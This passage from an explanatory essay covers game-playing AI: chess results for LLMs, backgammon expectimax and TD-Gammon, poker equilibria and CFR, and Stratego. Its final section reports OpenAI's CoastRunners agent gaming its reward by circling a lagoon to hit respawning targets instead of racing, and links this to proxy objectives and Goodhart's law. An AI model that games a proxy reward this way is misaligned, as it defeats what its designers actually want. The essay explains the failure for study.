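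The results depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers gave o4-mini the board and the legal moves directly, so that it only had to choose a move, its score rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent, counting draws as half. This probably helps explain why *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reported more positive results. It supplied the legal moves to nearly all of its 13 models, and most did better than a random player. The few that did worse mostly forfeited games by failing to give a legal move. None of the models beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur.

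In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked newer models for single moves in three kinds of position: familiar ones from well-known openings, unfamiliar ones reached after ten random moves by each side, and ones with pieces placed at random. With reasoning set to the minimum their settings allowed, the models made illegal moves far more often as the positions became less familiar.

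| Model | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, unfamiliar | Illegal moves, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers whose notation the checking program could not read, so the illegal-move figures overstate how often Claude misunderstood the rules. Among legal moves, GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as random choice in familiar positions, by Stockfish's evaluations, but did no better than random choice when the pieces were placed randomly. More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72 per cent, counting illegal moves as the worst possible result. The random positions may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and the researchers did not test people on them.

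The latest models seem much stronger in full games. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives GPT-6 Astra, on its medium setting, a rating of 1864, close to the 1816 of Maia-1900, a stronger version of the Maia engine. Astra had played only 14 games, so the margin of error is about 200 points either way. These ratings come from games against engines and other models rather than a random mover, but a model as strong as Astra would almost certainly beat a random mover nearly every time. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 on its low setting at only 758, on a different scale, and it still won 90 per cent of its games against a random mover and drew the rest.

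## Backgammon: maximising expected utility when dice decide

In every game so far, the players' moves alone decided the result. Backgammon adds two dice. Each player has 15 checkers and moves them along a track of 24 spaces, in the opposite direction to the opponent. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. The first player to bring all their checkers home and take them off the board (bear them off) wins. A win normally earns one point, but two if the loser has not borne off any checkers (a gammon), and in rare cases three.

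### Averaging over the dice

A program can't know what the opponent will roll next, but it knows the odds exactly. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls. Each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36, and each of the other 15 rolls has a probability of 2/36, because a roll such as 6-5 can come up in two ways. Backward induction therefore needs one more rule besides the maximum and the minimum: where the dice decide, the value is the average. For a legal move $a$,

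$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{d}P(d)\,\min_{b}V(s_{a,d,b})$$

Here $d$ runs over the opponent's 21 possible rolls, $b$ runs over the legal replies to each roll, and $V$ is the value of the resulting position to the player who is choosing. The program picks the move with the highest $Q$, a method called expectimax. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) explain in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* that backgammon players call a position's expected value its equity. Players measure equity in points.

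Except near the end of the game, $V$ has to be an estimate, and the dice greatly increase the number of positions a program must examine to look ahead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counts about 20 legal moves for each of the 21 rolls, which gives several hundred continuations per turn, far more than in chess. Backgammon programs therefore look at most a turn or two ahead. Many don't look ahead at all and instead score the position after each legal move with a network that has learned to estimate the average outcome over future rolls.

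Averaging also requires more of the evaluation function than minimax does. Minimax depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would not change its choice. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 0.5, and another leads with equal chances to positions worth 0.9 and 0. The first move is better, because the second averages only 0.45. If every score is cubed, the second move comes out ahead, by 0.36 to 0.13. A backgammon program therefore needs scores proportional to what the outcomes are worth.

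### An endgame with exact odds

Near the end of a game, we can work out the averages by hand. A player has rolled 2-1 with two checkers left, one six steps from coming off and the other four. The opponent, who rolls next, has three checkers, each one step from coming off. We ignore the doubling cube for now.

The opponent has a 1/6 chance of rolling a double, which gives four moves instead of two, so all three checkers come off and the game ends. Any other roll takes off two checkers and leaves the last for the following turn. So the player has a 5/6 chance of getting one more roll, and must bear off both checkers with it to win. The player can use the 2-1 to leave them in three different positions.

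| Checkers left on | Non-doubles that finish | Doubles that finish | Chance of finishing | Chance of winning | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 6-5, 6-4, 6-3, 6-2, 5-4, 5-3, 5-2 | all but 1-1 | 19/36 | 44.0% | −0.12 |
| 4 and 3 | 6-5, 6-4, 6-3, 5-4, 5-3, 4-3 | all but 1-1 | 17/36 | 39.4% | −0.21 |
| 6 and 1 | 6-5, 6-4, 6-3, 6-2, 6-1 | all but 1-1 | 15/36 | 34.7% | −0.31 |

The best choice is to leave the checkers on 5 and 2. A player who picked one of the three positions at random would win 39.4 per cent of the time.

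A player who makes the best choice still loses more often than not, and sometimes would have won with a worse one. If the player's last roll is 4-3, both checkers come off from 4 and 3 but not from 5 and 2. If it is 6-2 or 5-2, the reverse is true. The other 30 of the 36 possible rolls give the same result for both choices. Someone judging the choices by results alone would need about 900 games with each before the expected difference in win rate was twice its standard error.

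### Judging moves apart from results

In July 1979, a program called BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 in an exhibition match. Its programmer, Berliner, did not conclude that it was the better player. His paper *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) reports that the program made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, while Villa made no serious errors. The program also had somewhat better dice. Berliner had the program choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa's move was unforced, and it chose differently in 29. He judged its choice clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and left the other 21 for stronger players to judge. He estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one in three chance of winning such a short match against a world-class opponent.

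Players now judge individual moves with rollouts. A program plays out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, then compares the average results. Players measure a mistake by the equity it gives up, which is the regret defined earlier. In the endgame above, leaving the checkers on 4 and 3 gives up 0.09 points, whether or not the player goes on to win.

A rollout's accuracy depends on how well the program running it plays, but Tesauro notes that experts found rollouts by even intermediate programs reliable for most ordinary moves, though less so for doubling decisions. Rollouts by strong programs have overturned expert opinion. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play that three world-class commentators approved. Tesauro's program later rated another play higher, and its rollout estimated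 that play to be better by nearly a tenth of a point.

### How TD-Gammon learned

That program was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chances of four outcomes: a normal win or a gammon for either side. It learned by playing against itself, choosing the move with the highest estimated equity each time. After every move, it changed its weights by the rule

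$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\nabla_w Y_k$$

$w$ stands for the weights and $Y_t$ for one of the estimates at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how each weight affects the estimate at step $k$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the correction applies to the estimates for earlier positions. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because the program learns from the difference between successive estimates.

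Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If each position had its own stored estimate, the rule would raise the estimate for the position before the move by 0.01, and those for the two positions before that by 0.005 and 0.0025. In a network, the same correction also changes the estimates for similar positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so all the estimates ultimately depend on real outcomes. AlphaZero, by contrast, trains every estimate directly on the final result.

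The first games were random and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit opposing checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. With only the positions of the checkers as input, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, matching Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features made TD-Gammon much stronger than Neurogammon.

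Tesauro gives several reasons why backgammon suited this method. The dice lead the program into varied positions and help to bring even random games to an end. Small changes in a position usually make small changes in the chance of winning. Simple rules, such as that exposed checkers are bad, give better play than a typical beginner's, so the network could learn them first and the exceptions later. Nim has no such partly correct rules to learn first. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair built a competitive evaluation function by simple hill-climbing, without temporal-difference learning. Their result suggests that TD-Gammon succeeded partly because of the game itself.

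Tesauro reported these results against leading human players.

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Such short series are weak evidence of small differences in skill, and the move-by-move analysis was more informative. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, analysed dozens of games with rollouts and judged that TD-Gammon understood complex positions far better than he did. He thought people were still better in technical positions where they could calculate the answer, which is the reverse of the usual comparison with chess computers. TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened the game. For 30 years they had played an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by exposing a checker to try to claim a valuable point, but most switched to a less risky move after TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured it.

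The program's known weaknesses were small errors in endgames and doubling. Its equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. This did little harm when it chose between moves, because the resulting positions were similar and the errors mostly cancelled. But deciding whether to accept a double means comparing one estimate with a fixed loss, so the error in that estimate doesn't cancel. Tesauro had also left doubling out of the training and added a formula for it afterwards.

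In 1998, a later version lost a 100-game series to Malcolm Davis by eight points. According to rollouts, errors in its moves lost it 0.05 points per game, compared with 0.18 for Davis, but one mistaken double led to a loss of 32 points. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro claimed that the program surpassed even the best human players when it looked a little way ahead.

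### Today's programs and exact endgames

Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, returned to Tesauro's approach with a larger network and no hand-made features. PureTD learned both moves and doubling from self-play. Training a network of this strength from scratch takes about 250 million games, or 70 hours on one workstation. Over ten million games, PureTD without look-ahead beat GNU Backgammon, a standard open-source program, by 0.027 points per game, even though GNU Backgammon looked one turn ahead. When GNU Backgammon looked two turns ahead, it won by 0.021 points per game.

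Strehl also scored the programs with eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that many players use for analysis. Its performance rating is

$$\text{PR}=500\times\frac{\text{total equity lost}}{\text{number of unforced decisions}}$$

so lower is better. One 0.09-point mistake, like the one in the endgame above, among 100 otherwise perfect decisions gives a rating of about 0.5. Players who achieve 2.5 or less can earn the title of Super Grand Master, which only two living people hold, and players generally regard anything below about 2 as superhuman. The table gives the ratings for PureTD, GNU Backgammon and Open Sage, another open-source program.

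| Program | No look-ahead | One turn | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Open Sage | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.40 |

PureTD's 0.80 means an average loss of 0.0016 points per decision. But eXtreme Gammon's values are estimates, so a rating of zero would mean only that eXtreme Gammon had found no errors. In one position, larger versions of PureTD rated a daring hit slightly above the alternatives, while eXtreme Gammon scored it as a blunder of at least 0.2 points. Rollouts with the standard PureTD network favoured the hit by about 0.1 points, but a GNU Backgammon rollout narrowly favoured a quieter move, and nobody has an exact table that shows which is better.

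Exact tables exist for endgames in which the two sides have passed each other and are bearing off. GNU Backgammon's *makebearoff* program can generate a two-sided database, which gives the exact chance of winning for every combination of both players' positions. It can also generate a one-sided database, which covers each player's position separately and is only approximate, since the best move can depend on how soon the opponent will finish.

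The mailing-list post *on a forum I've found this* (2009) describes a small two-sided database that covers up to six checkers per side, all on the player's last six points. Each side has 924 possible positions, so there are about 854,000 combinations, including the endgame worked out above. With nine checkers per side, there are 25 million combinations and the file takes up 580 MB, according to the blog post *one sided bearoff databases* (2012). With all 15, there would be about 2.9 billion combinations, which would fill about 68 GB at the same rate. A modern computer could store that, but the whole game has more than 10²⁰ positions, so most of a backgammon game depends on learned estimates, as the middlegame does in chess.

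### What the doubling cube shows about objectives

A backgammon game starts with a stake of one point. Before rolling, a player may offer to double it. If the opponent refuses, they lose the current stake at once. If they accept, the game continues for twice as much, and only they may make the next double. Players track the stake with a marked die called the doubling cube.

Suppose the players are playing for money, and ignore gammons and later doubles. Refusing a double costs one point. Accepting it with a chance $p$ of winning is worth

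$$2p-2(1-p)=4p-2.$$

Accepting is at least as good as refusing when $4p-2\ge-1$, or $p\ge 25\%$. At exactly 25 per cent, a player who accepts four doubles expects to win two points once and lose two points three times, for a net loss of four points, the same as refusing all four. In real games, the right to redouble makes accepting more attractive, while the risk of losing a gammon makes it less so.

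In a match, players want to be first to reach a target score, so they value points only as a way to get there. Suppose the trailing player needs two points, the leader needs one, and the trailing player has a 45 per cent chance of winning the current game. Assume again that there are no gammons or later doubles, and that each side has an even chance of winning a final game if there is one.

Without a double, the trailing player has to win this game and then the final one, which happens 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5 per cent of the time. With a double, winning this game wins the match. The leader should accept, because refusing gives up a point and leaves an even final game, while accepting gives a 55 per cent chance of winning the match.

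| Trailing player's choice | Expected points in this game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| Don't double | −0.1 | 22.5% |
| Double | −0.2 | 45% |

A program that maximises expected points does not double, and it wins half as many matches as one that maximises match wins. It calculates the odds correctly and chooses consistently, but its utility function is wrong for the match because it treats losing two points as worse than losing one, when the trailing player loses the match either way. In a money game, a program that doubles at 45 per cent makes the worse choice, because doubling increases its expected loss by a tenth of a point.

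The simplifications make the gap somewhat larger than it would be in practice. If a fifth of the trailing player's wins were gammons, those gammons would win the match without a double, and the player's chance of winning the match without doubling would rise from 22.5 to 27 per cent. A later opportunity to double would also raise that chance.

The objective can also change which move is best. Strehl gives a position in which running with a back checker is best when each side needs one more point, since gammons then make no difference. Running wins about 0.4 percentage points more games than a safer play, but loses 19 percentage points more gammons. In the money game, where the opponent can win extra points, running scored 0.08 points worse in a rollout. A program with GNU Backgammon's usual arrangement, which adds a doubling formula to a network trained without the cube, chose to run, while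 PureTD, which had learned with the cube in play, chose the safer move.

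## Poker: when the rational choice is partly random

Both players in backgammon can see the whole board, so a program reveals no hidden information by always playing the same move in the same position. A poker player who always acts the same way with the same cards soon reveals which cards they hold. Matching pennies is the simplest game with this problem. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails on a coin, then reveal their coins together. One player, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ.

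A matcher who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. If the matcher shows heads with probability $p$, an opponent who knows $p$ can hold the matcher's average result to $-|2p-1|$. That result is highest, at 0, when $p = 1/2$, so the matcher does best by tossing the coin. Game theorists call a policy that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

If both players toss their coins, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. A set of strategies with this property, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's equilibrium strategy is optimal in the sense used so far, because it guarantees the value of the game. Schmid points out that someone who plays equilibrium strategies in both seats cannot lose on average to any opponent.

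In chess, the value of a move depends only on the position it leads to. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that when information is hidden, as in poker, a decision's value also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A big bet with a strong hand earns little if the player never makes that bet with a weak one. This is why, as Li and colleagues note, AlphaZero's kind of search cannot minimise exploitability in poker.

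### How often to bluff

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet one more chip. After a bet, the opponent can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the opponent can also check or bet. If the opponent bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

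Nobody should call with the jack, which always loses, or fold the king, which always wins. The hard decisions are when to bluff with the jack and when to call with the queen.

Suppose the first player has checked with the queen. The second player holds the jack or the king with equal probability, always bets the king, and bets the jack with probability $b$. A bet then comes from the jack with probability $b/(1+b)$. Folding costs the first player one chip, while calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. Calling and folding are equally good when

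$$\frac{2b}{1+b}-\frac{2}{1+b}=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac13.$$

If the second player bluffs less often than this, the first player can fold every queen and lose less to the kings. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player can call with every queen and profit from the bluffs. At one third, neither change helps. One bet in four is then a bluff, so a caller with a queen wins 25 per cent of the time, which is just enough to break even when risking one chip to win the three in the pot.

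Similar reasoning shows that the second player should call with the queen a third of the time. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) gives the full solution. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, but the first player can bet the king with any probability $\gamma$, as long as they bet the jack with probability $\gamma/3$ and call with the queen with probability $(1+\gamma)/3$. In the simplest case, $\gamma=0$, the first player always checks, then calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. The table gives the first player's average result for this case.

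| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and their results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. No strategy can guarantee the first player a better result.

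### Calculated chances and blind chance

A first player who chooses at random, with equal probability, between the two legal actions at every decision is also unpredictable, but does much worse. This player loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent, three times the unavoidable loss, and 5/12 to an opponent who knows how they play. The random player sometimes folds the king and calls with the jack, which an equilibrium player never does. Equilibrium players randomise only between actions that are equally good against an equilibrium opponent.

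Mixing therefore doesn't conflict with maximising expected utility. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, note that a player who knows the opponent's strategy always has a best reply that involves no mixing. Players mix to leave the opponent nothing to exploit. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) measures this benefit for a program that plays competitive Pokémon, where both sides choose their moves at the same time. On a scale from −1 to 1, an opponent who knew the program's strategy could gain an average of 0.117 per decision if the program always played its most likely move, but only 0.0004 if the program used its full mix. These figures depend on the program's own model of each situation, so they don't show how exploitable it is over a whole game.

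Choosing actions uniformly at random loses heavily in full-sized poker. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Players usually measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested simple players and general language models against their company's poker program, which approximates an equilibrium. Over 100 hands, a uniformly random player lost 284.9 big blinds, while one that folded whenever it could lost 64.6. The best language model, GPT-5.3 on its highest reasoning setting, lost 16.

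Provost and colleagues distinguish mistakes that lose value even against a perfect opponent from mistakes of frequency, such as bluffing too rarely. Their benchmark detects only the first kind, because their program does not adapt to its opponents. The language models mixed their actions too little, so they would probably lose more to an opponent who studied them.

### Finding an equilibrium through regret

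Hold'em has too many decisions to solve by algebra. Most strong poker programs have relied on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself and gradually shifts towards actions that would have done better. At each decision, CFR uses a rule called regret matching. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, write its update as

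$$R^{t+1}(a)=R^{t}(a)+v(a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^{t}(a')\,v(a')$$

Here $v(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and the sum is what the current policy $\pi^t$ earned on average. The regret $R(a)$ is therefore how much more the program would have earned in total by always choosing $a$. In the next round, the program chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If there are none, it chooses uniformly at random among all actions.

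These are the first two rounds for a player of rock-paper-scissors, with the three numbers always in that order.

| Round | Policy | Opponent plays | Value of each action | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | paper | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | rock | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +2, +1 |

In the third round, the program plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

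CFR keeps separate regrets for every situation that a player can distinguish. In Kuhn poker, one such situation is holding the queen after a check and a bet, without knowing whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Suppose both players start with uniform policies. Each of the two deals has a probability of 1/6, and the opponent bets half the time, so each has a weight of 1/12. Folding is worth $-\frac1{12}-\frac1{12}=-\frac16$, calling is worth $\frac2{12}-\frac2{12}=0$, and the current policy is worth −1/12. Calling gets a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12, so in the next round the first player always calls with the queen. The opponent then loses more by bluffing than by checking, and later updates make bluffing rarer.

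The weights leave out the first player's own chance of checking, which is why these values are called counterfactual. If the weights included it, a player who had stopped checking the queen would never improve their play after a check. The program repeats these updates for both players at every decision, and the average of its policies over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

To see why, let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the two players' average strategies, and $\bar u$ the first player's average winnings over all the rounds. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, then no fixed strategy would have earned either of them more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round:

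$$\max_{x}\,u(x,\bar\pi_2)\le\bar u+\varepsilon,\qquad \min_{y}\,u(\bar\pi_1,y)\ge\bar u-\varepsilon.$$

So neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching away from their average strategy. Under regret matching, total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret shrinks towards zero.

This argument works only if $\bar u$ is both one player's winnings and the other's losses, which isn't true with three players. Gray and colleagues explain that in that case regret matching generally guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

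Even an exact Nash equilibrium offers less protection in a game with more than two players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a penny. All three showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails. A player who follows the heads equilibrium while the others follow the tails equilibrium loses two pennies every round.

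### Cepheus and the measured error

Heads-up limit hold'em has two players, fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of their 2015 article in *Science*, describes how the program Cepheus came close to solving the game. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. Cepheus used a faster version of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, so it can return to an action that once looked bad as soon as that action proves useful. The calculation ran for 1,579 rounds and took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each.

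Its creators could still compute a perfect opponent for the result. That opponent would win only 0.000986 big blinds per hand. For comparison, they imagined someone playing this perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. That makes about 61 million hands, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could hide an edge of up to

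$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.001$$

big blinds per hand. After a lifetime of play, the perfect opponent would still have about a one in twenty chance of being behind. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

They also compared how much earlier programs lost to Cepheus with how much they could lose to a perfect opponent. The figures are in big blinds per 100 hands.

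| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 44.1 | 1.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent would have won 23.5 big blinds per 100 hands from it. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Match results are therefore a poor guide to how a program would do against an opponent who looked for its weaknesses.

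Cepheus also played people through a public website. Among those who played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, the researchers ranked the players on half of their hands and measured the losses on the other half. Cepheus did not adapt to these players, so its profit came entirely from their mistakes.

### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programs in the 2010s solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent to test how well this worked.

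Local best response tests a poker program by playing against it, and requires access to the program's strategy. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again. As with any such opponent, its winnings give only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

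At its best, the tester won between 330 and 506 big blinds per 100 hands against each of four leading programs. Folding every hand would have lost only 75. One of the four, Slumbot, had finished second in the 2016 computer poker championship, losing just 1.2 per 100 to the winner. Grouping hands caused much of the problem. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. The tester lost to it when using only those sizes but won 240 per 100 when using others.

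Programs that recalculated their strategy during play did much better against people. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus, which solved the later rounds of each hand in more detail as it reached them, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017 and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus, playing six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time, won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of about 2.5. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5.

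Pluribus succeeded without the guarantee that equilibrium play gives in two-player games. Gray and colleagues' program for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, also lacked that guarantee. It used regret matching and ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular website. These results show that the method can work in larger groups, at least against the players it has been tested against, but they don't restore the guarantee.

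No-limit hold'em is still too large for an exact measurement like the one for Cepheus, and recent studies mostly report match results. Provost and colleagues' program beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. They describe their program's exploitability as close to zero, but a match against Slumbot can't establish that. Kubíček and colleagues trained a program by self-play on a single graphics processor and found it about as strong as the latest Slumbot. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested its program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits, against opponents trained to exploit it. These opponents gained about 1 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would gain 2 units per round.

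### Stratego and other large hidden-information games

In hold'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider them all. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached human expert level at Stratego without any search.

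Sokota and colleagues went further with Ataraxos, which they trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. One of its networks learns to predict the hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network and plays out candidate moves in each. It then adjusts the probabilities in its policy and uses them to choose a move.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. This was a harder test than an ordinary match because Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned money for each win or draw. But the result does not measure how exploitable Ataraxos is, and a specially trained opponent might still find a flaw, as happened with KataGo.

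*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Playing safe or exploiting a weak opponent

Like minimax in tic-tac-toe, equilibrium play can miss larger gains against a weak opponent. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin breaks even on average against someone who always shows heads, but could win every round. The table shows the same trade-off for the second player in Kuhn poker against a first player who chooses uniformly at random. The second player's best reply is to bet every hand after a check and to call a bet with the queen or king.

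| Second player's strategy | Chips per hand against the random player | Chips per hand against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Best reply to random play | +0.42 | −0.33 |
| Best reply in one hand out of seven, otherwise equilibrium | +0.20 | at least 0 |

The best reply earns two and a half times as much as the equilibrium, but loses heavily if the opponent is skilled and knows the strategy. Using it in one hand out of seven gives a small extra profit without risking a loss on average.

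In practice, a program also has to find out how its opponent plays. Hoehn and colleagues tested a program that does this in Kuhn poker, against six flawed opponents whose strategies never changed. The program spent some hands exploring, estimated the opponent's strategy, and then switched to the best reply. Even in this tiny game, it needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit against a typical opponent. It could earn more than the equilibrium strategy would much sooner, and switching after about 50 hands worked well in matches of up to 400. The program did much worse when it started with a strong but wrong belief about the opponent.

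Another option is to require evidence before taking the risk. One of the comparison programs in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* plays the equilibrium but tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of its hands. It switches to the best reply only after those tests have made money. This is less safe against an opponent who loses on purpose and then changes strategy.

A program can also learn about its opponent while playing safe. In Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium strategies all guarantee the same minimum average result, but Hoehn and colleagues found that those that bet the king more than 70 per cent of the time revealed more about the opponent. Programs that explored with these strategies went on to win more.

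## A boat race: competent pursuit of the wrong objective

Every program so far had an objective that matched what its designers wanted, except the backgammon program that counted points when it should have counted match wins. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another exception, a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they included the game in an internal test of how well programs learn racing games.

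They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The reward was the game's score. The trained program steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

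### Right for the score, wrong for the race

The next table uses invented numbers to separate the two objectives.

| Policy | Average score | Chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|
| Steer at random | 100 | 0% |
| Take the fastest line | 800 | 60% |
| Finish, with detours for extra targets | 1,000 | 40% |
| Circle in the lagoon | 1,200 | 0% |

Circling has a regret of zero in points, while the fastest line has a regret of 400. But circling has a regret of 60 percentage points when measured by the share of races won.

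Suppose several programs each use the highest-scoring policy they have found. A weak program has found only random steering and the fastest line, so it takes the fastest line and wins 60 per cent of its races. A better program also finds the detours and wins 40 per cent. The best program finds the lagoon and wins no races, the same as with random steering. More accurate estimates don't help the programs win, because they are estimating the score rather than the chance of winning.

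DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward that a learner receives on the way to finishing a task. Such rewards are useful because a beginner may almost never finish, and so would almost never receive a reward for finishing. But they can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest case, that means giving each place a value $\Phi$ and rewarding a move from $s$ to $s'$ by

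$$F(s,s')=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In CoastRunners, the boat earns points every time it circles because the targets reappear. If it instead gained a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would earn nothing.

### When a proxy objective fails

The score was a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the researchers wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote the usual warning about proxies, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among people trying to finish a CoastRunners race, those who score higher probably also tend to race better. The program searched a much wider range of policies and settled on one that earned a high score without racing well.

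Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the true result fall. Suppose the proxy $\hat X$ equals the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that an option with a proxy score of $\hat x$ then has an expected true value of

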